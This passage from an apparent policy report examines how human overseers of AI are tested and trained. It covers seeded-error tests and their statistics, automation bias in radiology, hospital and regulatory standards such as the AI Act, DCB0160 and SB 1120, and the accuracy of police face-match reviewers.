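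Live testing measures how officers ordinarily perform, including on bad days. It also gives them feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get, because real bombs are rare. People who seldom see a target also become less inclined to report one, which is another reason to plant fake bombs.

The safety argument that rules out live tests for insulin pumps hardly applies here. The bomb is fictional, and the software reveals this before anyone calls the police. If the officer misses it, the bag is no more dangerous than before.

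Trust is also less of a problem, because the planted item is something for the officer to find, not a mistake by the machine. She learns that any bag may contain a bomb, which her job already requires her to assume. But a radiologist who discovers that her hospital plants false marks on scans learns that she can't trust the software's output even when it works. She may start to reject correct outputs or dismiss a real malfunction as another test. Bainbridge had the same worry about making computers fail on purpose to keep operators alert.

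Even in airports, some projected images look artificial, which could undermine the method, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger note in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*. If officers learn to recognise the fake images, their scores may partly measure that skill.

Hospitals and agencies could copy the airports' method more safely by planting a fictional case instead of altering a real one. A benefits agency could put an invented claim with a wrong flag into a caseworker's queue, and her decision on it would not affect any real claimant. AESIA's restriction to test environments would rule this out too, but the reason for the restriction would largely disappear if the benefits agency could guarantee that the invented claim never left the queue.

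That guarantee is easier to give for a claim than for a face match. An officer who accepts a fictional match may send a patrol car. The police force would have to stop the case before it reached anyone outside the room, and a single failure could end in a wrongful arrest, so police tests are better kept offline. Hospitals fall in between. A hospital could insert an old scan with a known diagnosis, but reading it takes time from a waiting patient.

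An employer that tests people during live work should tell them that it does so, but not when, and agree with them beforehand what will happen to the results. Individual scores also build up slowly, because a caseworker given two planted errors a month takes more than a year to receive 29.

### How many cases a test needs

The number 29 comes from a short calculation. If an overseer's true detection rate is p and each seeded error is an independent trial, her chance of catching all n errors in a test is pⁿ.

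If an overseer catches only 80 per cent of errors, her chance of catching 14 out of 14 is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4.4 per cent. A perfect score on 14 errors therefore supports a detection rate above 80 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Thirteen errors would be too few, because her chance of catching them all would be 5.5 per cent. To support a rate above 90 per cent, the test needs 29 errors, since 0.9²⁹ is about 4.7 per cent.

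The same reasoning applies to false overrides. Someone who wrongly rejects 3 per cent of correct outputs has a 4.9 per cent chance of accepting 99 correct ones in a row (0.97⁹⁹).

| Claim supported at 95% confidence | Cases needed with no mistake | Cases needed with one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate above 80% | 14 seeded errors | 22 seeded errors |
| Detection rate above 90% | 29 seeded errors | 46 seeded errors |
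| Detection rate above 95% | 59 seeded errors | 93 seeded errors |
| False-override rate below 3% | 99 correct cases | 157 correct cases |

A test needs at least 128 cases to show a detection rate above 90 per cent and a false-override rate below 3 per cent, which would take a caseworker nearly 11 hours at five minutes a file. A test with ten seeded errors can't establish even an 80 per cent detection rate, because a caseworker who catches three errors in four would catch all ten about once in 18 attempts.

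Passing these tests is also much harder than meeting the thresholds, so an employer that required a perfect score would fail most of its good overseers. An overseer who catches 95 per cent of errors on average has only a 23 per cent chance of catching 29 out of 29. If she also wrongly overrides 1 per cent of correct outputs, her chance of passing both halves of the 128-case test is about 8 per cent.

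The remedy is a longer test that permits some mistakes. It would need roughly 180 seeded errors to give the overseer who catches 95 per cent an 80 per cent chance of passing, while still excluding those who catch 90 per cent or less. Freely allowing retakes is a poor alternative. Someone who catches 80 per cent of errors has a 4.4 per cent chance of passing the 14-error test on the first attempt, but about a 13 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

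The figures also hold only if the seeded errors resemble the ones the system makes. If the scan software both misses bleeds and raises false alarms, testing an overseer on 29 missed bleeds gives no evidence about how well they catch false alarms. Bahner and colleagues found that practice with one kind of failure didn't protect people against another. Making a separate claim about each kind of error would require 29 of each.

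The proportion of errors in a test can also affect its results. In the 128-case test, 23 per cent of the outputs are wrong, compared with perhaps 5 per cent at work. An overseer who notices this will become more suspicious than usual, and both her rates may rise. A test with 29 errors at a 5 per cent error rate would need 580 cases, or about 48 hours at five minutes each. Few employers will pay for that in one sitting, but they could spread the cases over a year.

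An overseer who passes a test may still not be good enough to oversee a very accurate system. For example, an overseer who detects 90 per cent of a system's errors and wrongly overrides 3 per cent of its correct outputs has a detection to false-override ratio of 30. If missed errors and false overrides are equally harmful, that is enough for a system that errs in 5 per cent of cases, where the ratio must exceed 19, but not for one that errs in 1 per cent, where it must exceed 99.

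An agency that only wants to know whether its oversight works on average can test each person on far fewer seeded errors. It could, for example, give ten caseworkers three each. If they caught all thirty, that would be good evidence about the group but weak evidence about any one caseworker.

### A licence, a certificate for each system or the employer's word

Legislators could require overseers to have a general licence, a separate certificate for each system, or a signed statement from their employer. Pilots of larger aircraft need both a general licence and a rating for each type they fly, because someone who knows how to fly may not know how a particular aircraft behaves when something fails. Overseers similarly need to understand the particular system they oversee as well as oversight in general.

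| | General licence | Certificate for each system | Employer sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | One course and examination per person | Many examinations, each with its own cases | Low, unless the employer runs a proper test |
| Model updates | Little affected, since it covers no model in detail | Needs new tests, possibly several times a year | The employer can retest at once |
| Staff supply | Holders can change employer or tool | May leave too few people for nights and holidays | Flexible |
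| False assurance | High: holders may never have seen the tool fail | Lower, while the certificate matches the version in use | High if the employer tests its own staff with easy cases |

A general licence could usefully cover what every overseer needs to know, such as the risk of automation bias, basic statistics and how to report a fault. But employers and courts might take it as proof that a caseworker is qualified to oversee any model, even if she knows nothing about the one she oversees.

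A certificate for each system fits the evidence on competence much better. Aircraft types change slowly, and pilots who move between variants of a type can take shorter training on the differences, but scan software may change every few months. With four releases a year, twelve versions would come out before a three-year certificate expired.

Testing time also grows quickly with the number of overseers and tools. A hospital with ten radiologists and five AI tools would need 50 certificates. If each required 128 cases at two minutes a case, one round of tests would take about 213 hours, and repeating them after each quarterly release would take more than 850 hours a year. A hospital could reduce this by retesting only the kinds of error that a new version might affect, provided the supplier told it what had changed. AESIA similarly advises deployers to pay special attention to training and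 evaluation when there is new data or a new version of the model.

Having employers sign off their own overseers' competence is the cheapest option and probably the one most organisations will choose, since Article 26 of the AI Act leaves the method to them. Employers know the tool, the cases and the working conditions, but they also need to fill shifts, which may influence their decision. ISO/IEC 17024 requires a certification body that certifies its own employees to adopt procedures to stay impartial, but no such rule applies to a hospital manager who signs off staff.

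Certification by an outside body may not suit every public post. The introduction to the 2026 edition acknowledges that public services and governmental operations can still need alternatives. A benefits agency with its own model may be the only organisation with realistic test cases, and it can't publish its claimants' files for a certification body to use.

The best compromise is probably for the employer to run the test while an outside body, or another hospital with the same software, chooses the seeded errors, keeps them secret, sets the pass mark and inspects the results. The test would need a large stock of cases, because staff talk to one another and would soon learn the answers to reused ones. The employer could then issue a certificate that names the software version, the kinds of error tested, both rates and the date. A benefits agency would have to use auditors or other public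 bodies with lawful access to the files.

An overseer who fails such a test need not lose her job. A radiologist who can't reliably catch the software's errors may still read scans well without it, and her hospital could let her do that until she passes.

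## How are clinicians prepared to oversee medical AI?

Clinicians have an advantage over most overseers because they have already passed examinations in the work that the AI system helps with. A radiologist in the UK has completed medical school, specialist training and several rounds of examinations. The General Medical Council (GMC), which licenses doctors there, confirms every five years that she is still fit to practise, and she can lose her licence for serious failings.

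A clinician's licence shows that she can recognise a bleed on a scan, but not that she knows which bleeds her hospital's software tends to miss. She may have qualified years before the hospital bought the software. Her licence stays the same when the provider releases a new version, or when she moves to a hospital that uses a different product.

Medical regulators have mostly dealt with this gap by applying their general standards to AI. The GMC's *Good medical practice* (2024) requires doctors to recognise and work within the limits of their competence, which also applies when they use software to read a scan. In the US, the Federation of State Medical Boards' *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) holds physicians responsible for their decisions and expects them to be able to explain why they followed or rejected an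 AI system's advice. A radiologist who accepts a false all-clear therefore can't defend herself to her regulator just by blaming the software.

These standards largely leave doctors to judge their own competence with a given tool, although overseers often misjudge theirs.

### How far experience protects a reader

The gap in the licence would matter little if clinical skill alone were enough to catch AI errors. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested this with 27 radiologists in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and rated how suspicious each one looked on the standard scale, BI-RADS. A supposed AI system suggested a BI-RADS category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were right for the first ten, which served as training, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

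| Experience | Radiologists | Right category when the suggestion was right | Right category when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, the three groups of radiologists were almost equally accurate, so a head of department who looked only at ordinary cases would not notice which radiologists depended on the tool. When the suggestion was wrong, more experienced radiologists did better, but even the very experienced ones chose the right category less than half the time.

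The suggestions were right for 70 per cent of the 40 test mammograms. The figures in the table imply that the inexperienced radiologists were right for about 62 per cent, the moderately experienced for 64 per cent and the very experienced for 71 per cent. Only the very experienced group did better than it would have by accepting every suggestion, and the difference was about one percentage point.

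These numbers are limited evidence, partly because the top group had only five members. Some of the errors may not have been automation bias, because every reading came with a suggestion and it isn't known how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misread without one. A wrong category also does not always harm the patient, because neighbouring categories can lead to the same next step. Still, the experiment does not support exempting a hospital's senior staff from training on a new tool.

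In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (2023), Wang, Ding and colleagues asked 40 clinicians to decide from MRI scans whether a knee ligament, the anterior cruciate ligament, had torn. Each clinician assessed 200 ligaments both with and without AI, which allowed the researchers to separate the harm from the benefit.

AI raised the clinicians' average accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 per cent. It also reduced the standard deviation of their accuracy from 13.1 to 1.9 percentage points, so the weaker readers must have gained most. But automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the remaining mistakes, and it affected clinicians at every level of expertise.

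For the average clinician, that means about 26 mistakes in 200 cases without AI and about seven with it. In about three of those seven, the AI led the clinician to abandon a correct answer. It must therefore have corrected about 22 of the original 26 mistakes. A hospital would be foolish to give up that benefit because of the three new mistakes, but it could still try to prevent them.

Wang and colleagues suggested reducing automation bias by hiding the AI's answer when it was likely to mislead. They found a range of AI outputs that misled more often and, using a statistical model, estimated that withholding them would reduce automation bias by 41.7 per cent. The approach still needs testing with clinicians who know that the software sometimes withholds answers. They might take a missing answer as a warning, or stop looking for errors in the answers they do see.

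### Why a large screening trial came out well

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested AI as part of a complete breast screening service. Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to either this standard reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

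Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, with 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group. To find out whether the single readers were missing dangerous cancers, the researchers still had to wait for data on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next appointment.

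The results for interval cancers, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2026, were reassuring:

| Result | Reading with AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

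The rate of interval cancers was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial therefore did not show that AI support prevents interval cancers, but it did rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent, as it was designed to do. The gain in sensitivity may overstate the benefit, because it counts every cancer found at screening as a success, including any that grew so slowly that it would never have harmed the woman.

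Radiologists who are easily misled by AI can still run a better screening service with it, partly because the harm depends on how often the AI is wrong. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the inexperienced radiologists lost about 60 percentage points of accuracy when the suggestion was wrong. If 30 per cent of suggestions are wrong, as in the test, their overall accuracy falls by 18 points (0.3 × 60). If 5 per cent are wrong, it falls by only three points, and the help they get on other cases can easily outweigh that.

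The two studies also made different comparisons. Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists given wrong advice with radiologists given right advice. MASAI compared a service that used AI with one in which two radiologists worked without it, and they also miss cancers. The AI service kept a second reader for the examinations with the highest risk scores, where another opinion was most likely to help. Its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, so the trial provides little evidence about how a department of beginners would manage.

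MASAI does not show how the radiologists behaved when the software was wrong. Some of the 82 interval cancers in the AI group may well have been visible on mammograms that a radiologist passed because the software had scored them as low-risk. The trial's overall result can be good even if this happened, as Wang and colleagues' figures show on a smaller scale.

The evidence from the MASAI trial supports only the arrangement it tested. A hospital could not claim the same results if it bought the same software but had one radiologist read every examination, including those with a score of 10, or if it used a different product on patients with symptoms. The trial also does not show whether clinicians keep their unaided skill, which may have declined in the Polish colonoscopy study.

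### Guidance for departments and hospitals

Professional bodies have begun to describe how departments should support the individual clinicians who read scans. The Royal College of Radiologists, which sets specialist examinations in the UK, published *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* in 2024. It treats training users and monitoring the software after launch as part of deployment. The guidance is advisory, so a department that ignores it doesn't break any law, but it may have trouble justifying that decision after an accident.

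The National Health Service (NHS) has approached the problem through education. In *Developing healthcare workers' confidence in artificial intelligence* (2022), Health Education England and the NHS AI Lab divided staff into five groups by role, from those who set policy to those who use the tools. A radiologist who also chose her department's software would belong to more than one group. They recommended general education about AI and training on the specific product. The product training is important because a general course did not stop wrong advice from misleading the physicians in the Pakistani trial. A capability framework followed in 2023, which employers and educators can use to plan courses, but it does not oblige them to run any.

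In 2024, the American College of Radiology launched ARCH-AI, a recognition programme for imaging sites. To gain recognition, a site must set up a group to govern its use of AI, keep an inventory of its algorithms, document how it trains staff and monitor how the algorithms perform. It must also take part in the college's registry, which collects performance data from many sites. These data could reveal errors that a single hospital is unlikely to notice because they are rare, such as one extra missed bleed a month at each of 50 hospitals after an algorithm is updated.

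The broadest US guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, covers every kind of health organisation. The Joint Commission, a non-profit that accredits US hospitals, issued it in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which brings together health systems, technology firms and patient groups. Its seven elements include governance, monitoring and the assessment of bias, and the last is education and training.

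At a minimum, a hospital should define and document how it will give users the tool's documentation and training for their role. It should also decide which tools require training before launch and which require regular training afterwards. AI literacy for the whole workforce is a lower priority, which the hospital should only consider. Until 2028, the AI Act puts general AI literacy ahead of training on specific tools, which serves a radiologist less well.

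The Joint Commission and CHAI also recommend that hospitals report AI-related safety events confidentially to an independent organisation, which can share the lessons without naming the hospital. This could improve clinicians' training, because a trainer with reports from a hundred hospitals could collect enough examples of each kind of failure for a practice set.

However, the guidance does not recommend testing whether users catch errors. Its monitoring element recommends that hospitals compare the AI's outputs with known results, which tests only the software. A hospital that has assembled cases with known results could also show them to its radiologists and, with little extra work, learn the detection rates of both the software and the radiologists.

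A voluntary certification followed in June 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that any healthcare organisation can apply, even if the Joint Commission does not accredit it, and that the programme does not certify individual products. One of the five assessment areas combines training with transparency and education.

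Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a hospital network in New Jersey, announced in July that it was the first to earn the certificate. The network trains staff for their roles and in general AI literacy, so that they can "confidently explain how these tools support patient care". However, a nurse can explain a tool fluently and still miss its mistakes. The network may be doing more than its press release describes, but the certificate, like an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, covers the organisation and not the individual radiologist.

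| Source | Whom it covers | Is it binding? | Training on the specific tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMC standards | Every doctor licensed in the UK | Yes | Left to the doctor |
| Federation of State Medical Boards | US physicians, through their state boards | Only where a state board adopts it | Left largely to the physician |
| Royal College of Radiologists | UK imaging departments | No | Recommended |
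| NHS education reports | NHS employers and educators | No | Recommended |
| ARCH-AI | Imaging sites that apply | Only as a condition of recognition | The site must document it |
| Joint Commission certification | US health organisations that apply | Only as a condition of the certificate | Expected for each role |

The only standard in the table that binds every doctor it covers is the least specific about AI. More specific guidance could become binding in the US. According to the National Law Review, the Joint Commission's guidance is likely to influence future accreditation. Many hospitals rely on that accreditation to qualify for payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, so they would find it hard to refuse a requirement added to it.

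### A clinician who signs off the software

Two standards dating from 2009, long before the AI Act, give England a form of oversight that goes beyond individual cases. DCB0160 applies to health and care organisations that deploy IT systems, and DCB0129 applies to the manufacturers. Both require the organisation to appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be an experienced clinician with current professional registration and knowledge of risk management. A hospital that buys scan software should therefore have its own officer, and so should the manufacturer.

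The officer's work starts with hazards, meaning things that could harm a patient. For the scan software, one hazard is that it reports "no bleed" when there is one and the radiologist accepts the answer. The officer and her colleagues record the possible causes, then rate how severe and how likely the harm would be. They list controls that reduce the risk, such as having the radiologist read the whole scan before seeing the software's result. They then rate the remaining risk and write a clinical safety case report setting out the argument that this risk is acceptable, which the officer signs off.

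This is systemic oversight. Gaube and colleagues also assign clinical safety officers to watch for drift, a gradual decline in the software's performance. The officer can check, for example, whether the night shift overrides the software less often than the day shift, which a radiologist with a full reading list can't do. The officer's name and signature are also on the file, so everyone knows who judged the software safe enough to use.

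The officer's judgement is only as good as the evidence for the controls. "The radiologist checks every output" is an obvious control to put in the hazard log, but it doesn't show how many of the software's errors radiologists catch. Suppose the software misses five bleeds in every 1,000 scans. If radiologists catch 60 per cent of those, two patients per 1,000 scans go home with an undiagnosed bleed. If they catch 90 per cent, one patient per 2,000 scans does. The log entry would be the same in both cases. A seeded-error test would measure how many they catch, and it would be sensible for the officer to demand one.

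In Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025), a consultant points out that the standard also doesn't specify the country where the holder of the post must be registered, and that NHS England, which runs the health service, has indicated that registration abroad is acceptable. The consultant doubts whether someone who has never worked in the NHS and could not practise in the UK can properly oversee a UK safety assessment. This concern is reasonable because many of the hazards come from how a particular hospital works.

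DCB0160 is under revision. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* confirms that version 3.2 of DCB0160, from 2018, is still current, but acknowledges that the two standards do not adequately address the risks of AI. They were written when suppliers delivered a system in one piece. Suppliers now change software in short cycles, and a safety case can become outdated within months. In 11 focus groups in 2025, participants identified AI governance as a critical gap and wanted stronger monitoring after launch.

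They also thought the means of enforcing the standards were insufficient. Health and care bodies must "have regard to" DCB0160, so they must take it into account but may depart from it for good reason. Under stronger powers that Parliament has since created, new information standards can bind organisations (since July 2025) and IT suppliers (since February 2026). The existing version of DCB0160 keeps its weaker status, but NHS England expects future revisions to use the new powers.

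According to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. The next step is a report on the responses and the proposed changes. Until a new version appears, a hospital that deploys AI has to adapt a standard written for ordinary software, and its safety officer's training may not have covered how a model's performance can change over time.

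### Medical devices after the AI Act amendment

In the EU, the duty to assign competent overseers will come from Article 26 of the AI Act, provided that medical devices remain under the Act. The device industry tried to have them removed. The trade association MedTech Europe wanted a single set of rules for AI devices, within device law, according to *AI Act deal lands* (2026), its account of the political agreement in May. Makers of industrial AI won an exemption after pressure from Germany, but makers of medical devices did not.

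The difference comes from Annex I of the Act, which lists product laws in two sections. For products under Section A, the high-risk rules apply together with the product law. For products under Section B, only a few articles of the Act apply, and these don't include Article 14 on design for oversight or Article 26 on deployers. The amendment in the Official Journal of the European Union moved machinery from Section A to Section B and left medical devices in Section A.

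Most medical AI is therefore high-risk, and the duties for it start on 2 August 2028. Taylor Wessing notes two possible exceptions. The first is some devices in the lowest risk class, which manufacturers may certify themselves. The second is a purely auxiliary AI feature within a device, such as one that only makes the device more convenient to use, unless its failure would endanger someone. The software that looks for bleeds belongs to neither group.

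This may not last until 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of device law that would move medical devices to Section B, as *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices* (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026) describes. If the reform passed in that form, the hospital would no longer have a duty under Article 26 to assign a competent radiologist to the scan software. Device law mainly regulates manufacturers, so it would need a new provision to restore that duty.

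Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026, by 28 votes to 3 with 6 abstentions. The committee wants to remove requirements duplicated in the AI Act and device law, and wants the Commission to draft tailored rules for AI devices. It also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December and would then have to negotiate with the member states.

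A hospital therefore can't be sure which law will govern its overseers in 2028, or how much that law will require. Waiting to find out before training them would be unwise, because the software is already in use and can make errors whichever law applies.

### Clinicians who decide on insurance cover

Some clinicians oversee AI without treating the patient. US health insurers employ doctors and nurses to review whether a treatment is medically necessary, and increasingly use software to sort or assess the requests. A wrong refusal can delay an operation.

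Under California's SB 1120, in force since 1 January 2025, an AI tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the specific clinical issues, may decide whether care is medically necessary. The reviewer must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

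The law also bars the software from basing its result only on data about groups of patients, and requires the insurer to review the software's performance periodically and let state regulators inspect it. The ban covers denying, delaying and modifying care, so an insurer has a good argument that software may still approve a request by itself. Allowing this makes sense if a wrongful refusal does more harm than an unnecessary payment. The ban on delaying care could prove the most far-reaching part, because a tool that sends some requests to a slow queue affects those patients before any doctor has looked at them.

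SB 1120 is stricter than Article 26 of the AI Act in one respect, because it specifies who must decide and what that person must consider. The reviewer must be clinically competent to judge the case, so an eye surgeon, for example, probably couldn't refuse a spinal operation. But she doesn't have to know how the software reached its recommendation or which patients it tends to be wrong about, and nobody has to test whether she would notice an error.

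The law also doesn't set a minimum time for each case. A licensed doctor can sign refusals in bulk, and her licence is no evidence of how long she spent on each one. The law leaves out many Californians, because states generally can't regulate health plans that employers fund themselves.

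## How are police staff prepared to oversee AI?

A police officer who checks a face match may never have taken a test in comparing faces, whereas a radiologist has passed exams in reading scans. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019) report in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* that many organisations treat attending a course as proof of competence.

Comparing strangers' faces is harder than it feels. In tests with unfamiliar faces, both novices and trained staff typically get 20 to 30 per cent of answers wrong, although most people can recognise a friend in a blurred photograph.

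### From a candidate list to an arrest

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit while a security camera filmed him. A Michigan State Police examiner searched a database with a still from the video, and the software returned 243 photographs ranked by similarity. The examiner picked the ninth, an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. Her report to the Detroit police carried a warning in capital letters that the match was only a lead and did not justify an arrest.

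A detective put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. She chose Williams. A magistrate issued a warrant, and in January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Williams says that he held the still next to his face during the interview, and that one of the detectives remarked that the computer must have got it wrong.

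Several people could have stopped this arrest. The table sets out what people in these roles usually see and what they can refuse.

| Person | What they see | What they can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The image from the crime and a ranked list of candidates, often with scores | To search with a poor image, or to pick anyone from the list |
| Investigating officer | The reviewer's candidate and the case file | To treat the candidate as a suspect without other evidence |
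| Witness | A line-up of photographs | To pick anyone |
| Prosecutor or judge | The officer's written account | To bring a charge or issue a warrant |
| Arresting officer | The warrant or match, and the person | To arrest without a warrant if the person's documents or answers don't fit |

Only the investigating officer is well placed to look for evidence unrelated to faces, such as phone records or a work rota. If she doesn't look for it, everyone who reviews the case later will be judging the same facial resemblance again.

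A photo line-up held after a face search usually isn't separate evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) explained why in a lawsuit quoted in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). The software selects people who look like the culprit, so even a false match resembles the culprit. The police then fill the rest of the line-up with photographs of people who resemble the match rather than the culprit. A witness who remembers the culprit well may therefore choose the innocent person.

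Similarity scores can also mislead. A score of 85 per cent shows how alike two faces are on the software's own scale, not how likely they are to belong to the same person. That likelihood also depends on the image, the size of the database and whether the culprit is in it.

### Why two reviewers may count as one

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act adds a safeguard for remote biometric identification. The provider's oversight measures must ensure that the deployer does not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Recital 73 allows one of them to be the system's operator and suggests that automatically logging the checks could be enough.

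The two-reviewer rule may not apply to the police. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) notes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. On that wording, a police force needs a law to exempt it and can't exempt itself just because it is short of reviewers. The exception could have the odd result that a stadium using face recognition to keep out banned fans would need two reviewers, while a police force using it to arrest people might need only one.

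How much the second reviewer helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer accepts 20 per cent of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both accept a given false match in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, of cases. In general, if q is each reviewer's rate and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes, the chance that both accept is

q² + ρq(1−q).

This rises to 12 per cent with a correlation of 0.5 and 20 per cent with a correlation of 1. With a correlation of 1, the force is paying for a second reviewer who catches nothing the first one missed.

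Two reviewers who both see a high score are likely to be biased in the same direction. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) tested a similar effect in three experiments, in which people compared pairs of faces already labelled, for example, as "same" or "different". They were consistently less accurate when the label was wrong. A second reviewer who knows the first one's decision could be influenced by that as well.

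The draft European standard on human oversight has clauses on reviewers' competence and independence, according to DIN. A police force could hide the score, the ranking and the first reviewer's decision from the second reviewer. But no screen design can make reviewers' mistakes fully independent, because some strangers look alike. One bank record placing the suspect in another city would help more than a third or fourth person looking at the same two photographs.

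Requiring both reviewers to agree on a match also means that more true matches are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 10 per cent of true matches and their mistakes are independent, the pair rejects 19 per cent. That may be acceptable before an arrest, but less so when the police are searching for someone who is about to hurt a child.

### How well people read a candidate list

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested people on the reviewer's task with real passport photographs. Software searched a large Australian passport database for each applicant and returned the eight most similar faces. In half the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or decide that none of the faces matched.

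The 24 passport officers who used such software in their daily work were right in 48.1 per cent of cases. The 48 untrained participants, mostly students, scored 47.6 per cent. Seven specialist examiners, who did detailed face comparisons and had much more training, scored 69.1 per cent.

The applicant was missing from half the lists, so someone who answered "not here" every time would have scored 50 per cent. The passport officers scored slightly lower because, although they found some of the applicants, they also chose many wrong faces.

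Years in the job made no measurable difference to the passport officers' scores. They had 8.2 years' experience on average and checked about 60 lists a day, but they can seldom find out which decisions were wrong. Individual scores ranged from 20 to 85 per cent, so some people were very good at the task and others probably should not have been doing it.

The examiners missed applicants who were on the list about as often as everyone else did. They did better because they chose the wrong face less often, a mistake that can get an innocent person arrested.

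A police reviewer might do better or worse than these figures suggest. The software is more than a decade old, and the photographs of adults were taken nearly ten years apart on average. Police reviewers may have longer than 18 seconds, which would particularly help examiners, who work slowly. But passport photographs are clear and taken from the front, while the burglar's face may come from a camera above a shop door. White and colleagues also found that a large database makes the reviewer's job harder, because the software can pick the closest lookalikes from millions of people.

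### Selecting for ability or training for it

Towler and colleagues reviewed eleven professional courses on comparing faces and tested four, including a half-day course that did not make people more accurate. They measured accuracy before and after training and compared the trainees with people who had taken unrelated or ineffective courses.

| Course | Trainees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two one-hour online courses | 60 students | No improvement |
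| Half-day course in person | 204 government staff who compared faces at work | No improvement |
| Three-day course in person | 32 UK police officers and civilian staff | Small gains on clear photographs, none on casework images |

The casework images paired a good photograph, such as a custody picture, with a poor one, such as a still from a security camera. The three-day course was meant to teach trainees to compare such pairs. Afterwards, the trainees scored 72 per cent on this task and the untrained comparison group scored 71 per cent.

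On the half-day course, 93 per cent of trainees believed they had improved. A force that judged the course by its feedback forms would have kept it, and its staff might have become more confident without becoming more accurate. Only two of the eleven courses mentioned research on how often people misidentify faces.

Towler and colleagues tested people straight after short courses, so they can't rule out a benefit from months of supervised practice, which examiners get. *When experience does not promote expertise* (2021) attributes examiners' skill to mentoring and careful deliberation, and recommends that other staff practise on fraudulent identities with feedback. Examiners may also be skilled because people with a talent for faces take the job and stay.

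*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) compared trained people with super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability to identify faces. In the study, 184 people judged the same 20 difficult pairs of photographs. The trained people included forensic examiners and reviewers, specialists who made quicker decisions than examiners, for example on visa applications (UNSW, *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers*, 2018).

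Everyone rated how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. The score is the chance that someone rates a random same-person pair higher than a random different-person pair, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect performance gives 1.

| Group or algorithm | Score (median for people) |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.68 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| Super-recognisers | 0.83 |
| Facial reviewers | 0.87 |
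| Facial examiners | 0.93 |
| Algorithm from 2015 | 0.68 |
| Best algorithm from 2017 | 0.96 |

These reviewers did far better than the students, unlike the passport officers in White and colleagues' test, who did a different task. But the reviewers had up to three months to finish, whereas the students took the test in one session, so extra time may explain some of the reviewers' advantage.

Averaging two examiners' ratings improved on one examiner alone, and averaging one examiner's rating with the best algorithm's worked better still. But the examiner and the algorithm in the experiment judged each pair separately, and the researchers combined their ratings afterwards, so a police force can't assume it will get the same benefit by showing a reviewer the software's output. In a database search, the software has already chosen the list of candidates, and the wrong ones are the people it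 is least able to distinguish from the culprit.

Later tests support selecting staff for their ability to recognise faces. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023), seven super-recognisers scored 76 per cent on the candidate-list test, compared with 69 per cent for forensic examiners and 46 per cent for students. The difference between super-recognisers and examiners was not statistically significant, but a significant result was very unlikely with so few people. *Selecting police super-recognisers* (2023) compared police super-recognisers with examiners on similar tests and reports that the results confirmed the super-recognisers' superior ability.

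However, Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, found that the judgements of naturally gifted super-recognisers clustered at high confidence, while trained examiners used the whole scale and agreed with one another more. That could matter a great deal to an investigating officer, who has a reason to keep looking if she is told "probably, but the image is poor" but may not if she is told "definitely him".

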